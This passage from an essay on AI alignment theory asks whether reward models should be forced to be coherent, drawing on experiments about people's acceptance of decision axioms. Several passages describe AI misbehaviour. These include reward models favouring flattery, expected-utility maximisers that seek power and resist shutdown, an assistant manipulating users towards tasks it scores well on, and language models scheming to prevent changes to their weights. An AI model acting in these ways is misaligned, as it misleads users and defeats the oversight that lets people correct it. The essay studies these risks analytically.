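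About 85% of subjects accepted each axiom. To check that they weren't agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each one, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only about 10% accepted these. But subjects who had accepted an axiom were no better at following it, violating it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others.

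The table shows how people responded to violations of rules they had accepted. The online rows come from a second experiment with 500 people. The remaining responses, 12% for transitivity and 3% to 6% in the other rows, fit none of the last three columns.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
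| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

This is good evidence that people regard cycles in their choices as mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they regard violations of independence that way. Online, three times as many people accepted independence as accepted its reverse, but those who broke a rule they had accepted revised their choices equally often for both rules. Some of these revisions may therefore reflect a willingness to follow any rule one has agreed to. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online subjects paid less attention, which would reduce the difference between the two rules. In their 2019 working paper, they interpreted most violations in the sample as mistakes, but in the published article they say only that violations can be mistakes.

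Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had found less willingness to change in 1974. They gave people written arguments for and against their answers to Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, and few changed their answers. These subjects had not endorsed any general rule beforehand. Even in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, where subjects had endorsed such rules, people changed their choices in only about a third of the cases where they had violated independence.

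The online subjects also answered ten questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, which tested how carefully they think. Those who scored above average were less likely than those who scored below average to change their choices to fit independence (27% against 36%) and more likely to drop it (30% against 17%). This is only a correlation, but it counts against assuming that everyone would accept independence after enough reflection.

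### What are the axioms for?

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009) that such conflicts are natural. A person sometimes gives up the particular choice and sometimes makes an exception to the rule, without having to abandon either in general. They also think rational beliefs need justification as well as coherence. Someone who knows nothing about an urn can satisfy Savage's axioms by picking a probability arbitrarily, but they consider it more rational for her to admit she has no basis for one.

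When people violate an axiom, Gilboa wrote in 2010, theorists can change the theory to describe people better or try to persuade people to follow the theory. With Postlewaite and Schmeidler, he later suggested that axioms could also help people with decisions they find hard. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants used an axiom this way. The choices that conflicted with it were the ones this person had found most difficult, and they changed all of them to what the axiom recommended.

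Fitting a reward model to inconsistent labels serves none of these purposes. The scores don't describe the annotator's choices accurately, and they can't persuade or help her because she never learns about the conflict. Suppose she prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, and agrees that this must be a mistake. Reversing any one of the three labels would remove the cycle, and transitivity doesn't determine which one to reverse. She may remember that she misread C, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels can only give all three responses the same score.

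A developer who wants to correct mistakes should therefore show annotators their conflicting labels and let them keep a conflict if they want to. This takes time and patience. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, subjects left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

### The practical case for a coherent target

Some of the best arguments for coherent scores come from critics of preference-based AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would give almost no guidance about new options. A reward model, by contrast, can score a response nobody has seen, and training can then favour or discourage it.

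A coherent model is also easier to inspect. Andrews suggests that once a model passes a test of rationality, researchers could work out which probabilities and utilities fit its choices, then look for unwanted values. If the choices contradict one another, no utility function fits them, so researchers have nothing definite to examine.

Coherence can improve predictions too. Andrews cites work from 2026 in which Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial choices that satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference. This training substantially improved its predictions of consumers' choices. Real consumers don't satisfy the axiom perfectly, but a model that starts from the assumption that they are roughly consistent can learn more from limited data.

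### Coherent scores for the wrong thing

Imposing coherence does not help if the target is bad, because a model with a terrible goal can still be perfectly coherent. Andrews therefore wants to use coherence penalties only alongside other training signals.

Flattery is a realistic example. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, note that people say they want accurate and honest AI systems but tend to reward agreement when they rate particular answers. A reward model that always scores agreement above correction is complete and transitive. If annotators' labels favour flattery most of the time but not always, training the model to favour it more consistently makes the problem worse.

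Careless labelling is only part of the problem. Kazeev and Phan argue that even coherent preferences that a whole community considers legitimate can harm the society that holds them. For instance, where bribery is normal, an assistant adapted to local preferences would help its users pay bribes. Utility theory gives no grounds for objecting, because it concerns how to satisfy preferences, not which ones to have.

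### Scores for preferences people don't have

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a coherent score can imply a preference that the person doesn't have. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She cares about both freedom and security but may have no settled way to weigh one against the other. A reward model will rank the two options anyway, and an AI system trained on it may then steer her towards whichever ranks higher.

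They describe a person making such decisions in three stages. She evaluates the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can in that context, and finally decides. Her preferences result from the weighing, so they can be missing or change with the context even if her values are stable. Standard comparison data contain only the final decision.

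How often this matters depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to trade off cost against quality or time against comfort. They object to using such a score to measure what is good for someone across her whole life.

Preferences also change over time. When people's preferences change because they learn a new fact, a developer can still aim for what they would want if they were well informed. This doesn't work when they take up a new way of life or get used to oppressive conditions, because neither their old preferences nor their new ones are better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. A system could then get high satisfaction scores by changing what people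 want, and developers could not detect this from the scores alone.

Researchers often overlook these distinctions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by everyone affected. For a general-purpose system, the standard is what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant is cautious about assuming that what a user wanted in one context is what she wants in another. It would help the would-be emigrant understand her options without pretending to know which is better. It respects a user's deeper values even when they conflict with her immediate requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them.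 It also refuses to harm others for her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this. Annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. The difference can be large. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but some of them might still think it shouldn't write them. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, standard training teaches a model an approximate standard of good assistance, and "human preferences" is a misleading name for the data.

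That depends on whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, which Lambert lists as an open question. Even if they follow the instructions, the standard can go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) accepts Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' description of annotators' judgments but objects that training fixes those judgments as they were when collected, while users and social norms keep changing.

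The axioms also remain relevant if we move from preferences to norms. Suppose response A is the most helpful, B the most honest and C the least harmful, and the rankings on these three standards match those of Ana, Bob and Carla. An annotator who compares two responses at a time and prefers the one that does better on most of the standards will produce the same cycle. The developer must still decide whether to fit a single score to that cycle.

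Kazeev and Phan also reject aggregated preferences, but they don't trust negotiation, because it may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. They would instead train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's preferences decide everything within those limits. For example, developers would measure accuracy by forecasting scores rather than users' approval.

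Kazeev and Phan argue that honesty must be a limit rather than one goal among several, because lies can have good results. Patients who are overconfident about a treatment follow it more reliably, so a system that only maximises health outcomes would learn to deceive them. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that this strict priority has to bend in practice. Users would abandon an assistant that lectured them when they asked for a sales pitch, so Kazeev and Phan would let it write a persuasive pitch but not a fake testimonial. Some governments also require models to endorse particular claims, so lawfulness and honesty can conflict. Somebody has to settle such cases, so fixed limits don't avoid the disagreements that negotiation was meant to resolve.

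*Positive Alignment* (2026) is less strict and allows standards suited to a role to override preferences in some circumstances.

### Does coherence make AI systems more single-minded?

Coherence might also be dangerous in itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results showing that expected utility maximisers with a wide range of goals seek power and resist shutdown. If greater coherence brings an AI system closer to such a maximiser, small errors in its goals could become more harmful.

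Rohin Shah has argued that coherence alone does not imply that an agent has plans or poses a threat, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. For example, a creature that just twitches on the ground has no plans and threatens nobody, but it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else.

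Grace replies that a theory can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She judges behaviour by whether it fits the agent's actual motives, not by whether an observer could invent motives that fit. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

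Grace expects agents that resolve their conflicts to keep roughly the goals they started with. If an agent sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It will then stop working against itself, much as a company gets more done under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing one another's decisions. Grace therefore thinks coherence tends to make agents pursue their goals more forcefully, although this may not apply to systems that have nothing like preferences.

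Shah's argument defeats the claim that coherence *guarantees* dangerous goals, while Grace considers what coherence does to an agent whose goals already conflict. The effect of imposing coherence should therefore depend on what a developer makes coherent. Penalising incoherent probabilities doesn't add goals, though better beliefs help an agent pursue the goals it has. A reward model doesn't act, but if its scores are consistent, they push the policy in the same direction throughout training.

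The range of situations that the preferences cover also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a route planner can be perfectly coherent about routes without having any preference about whether anyone uses it tomorrow, because it doesn't represent tomorrow. But an assistant that maximises its total reward across many tasks has an incentive to steer users towards tasks on which it scores well, even if each task has its own reward function.

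To remove this incentive, they suggest giving the assistant preferential gaps between different sequences of tasks, as in Thornley's proposal for shutdown. Their suggestion has a similar weakness. Suppose a user asks for help with either coding or travel each day, with equal probability, and coding is easy on half the days and hard on the others. The assistant could steer her towards coding on the easy days and travel on the hard ones. She would still ask for each equally often, so the gap between coding and travel would give the assistant no reason to refrain. Its coding results would improve and its travel results would stay the same, so it would have a reason to manipulate her.

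The LessWrong post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (around the start of 2025) starts from the observation that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights. A "VNM-agent", which behaves as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes, would do the same to protect its goals. Perhaps almost any mind does this once it is intelligent enough. Or the models may be imitating what people have written about AI, in which case different predictions might have led to different behaviour.

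The theorem can't show which of these explanations is right. It describes what follows from assumptions that real minds satisfy only approximately, and it doesn't imply that minds will come to satisfy those assumptions better. People sometimes calculate expected utilities and protect their goals, but the more reflective subjects in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment dropped the independence axiom about as often as they changed their choices to fit it. A better test would be to train similar models on different descriptions of how AI systems behave and see whether they still protect their goals as they become more capable. If they do so whichever descriptions they were trained on, imitation can't be the whole explanation.
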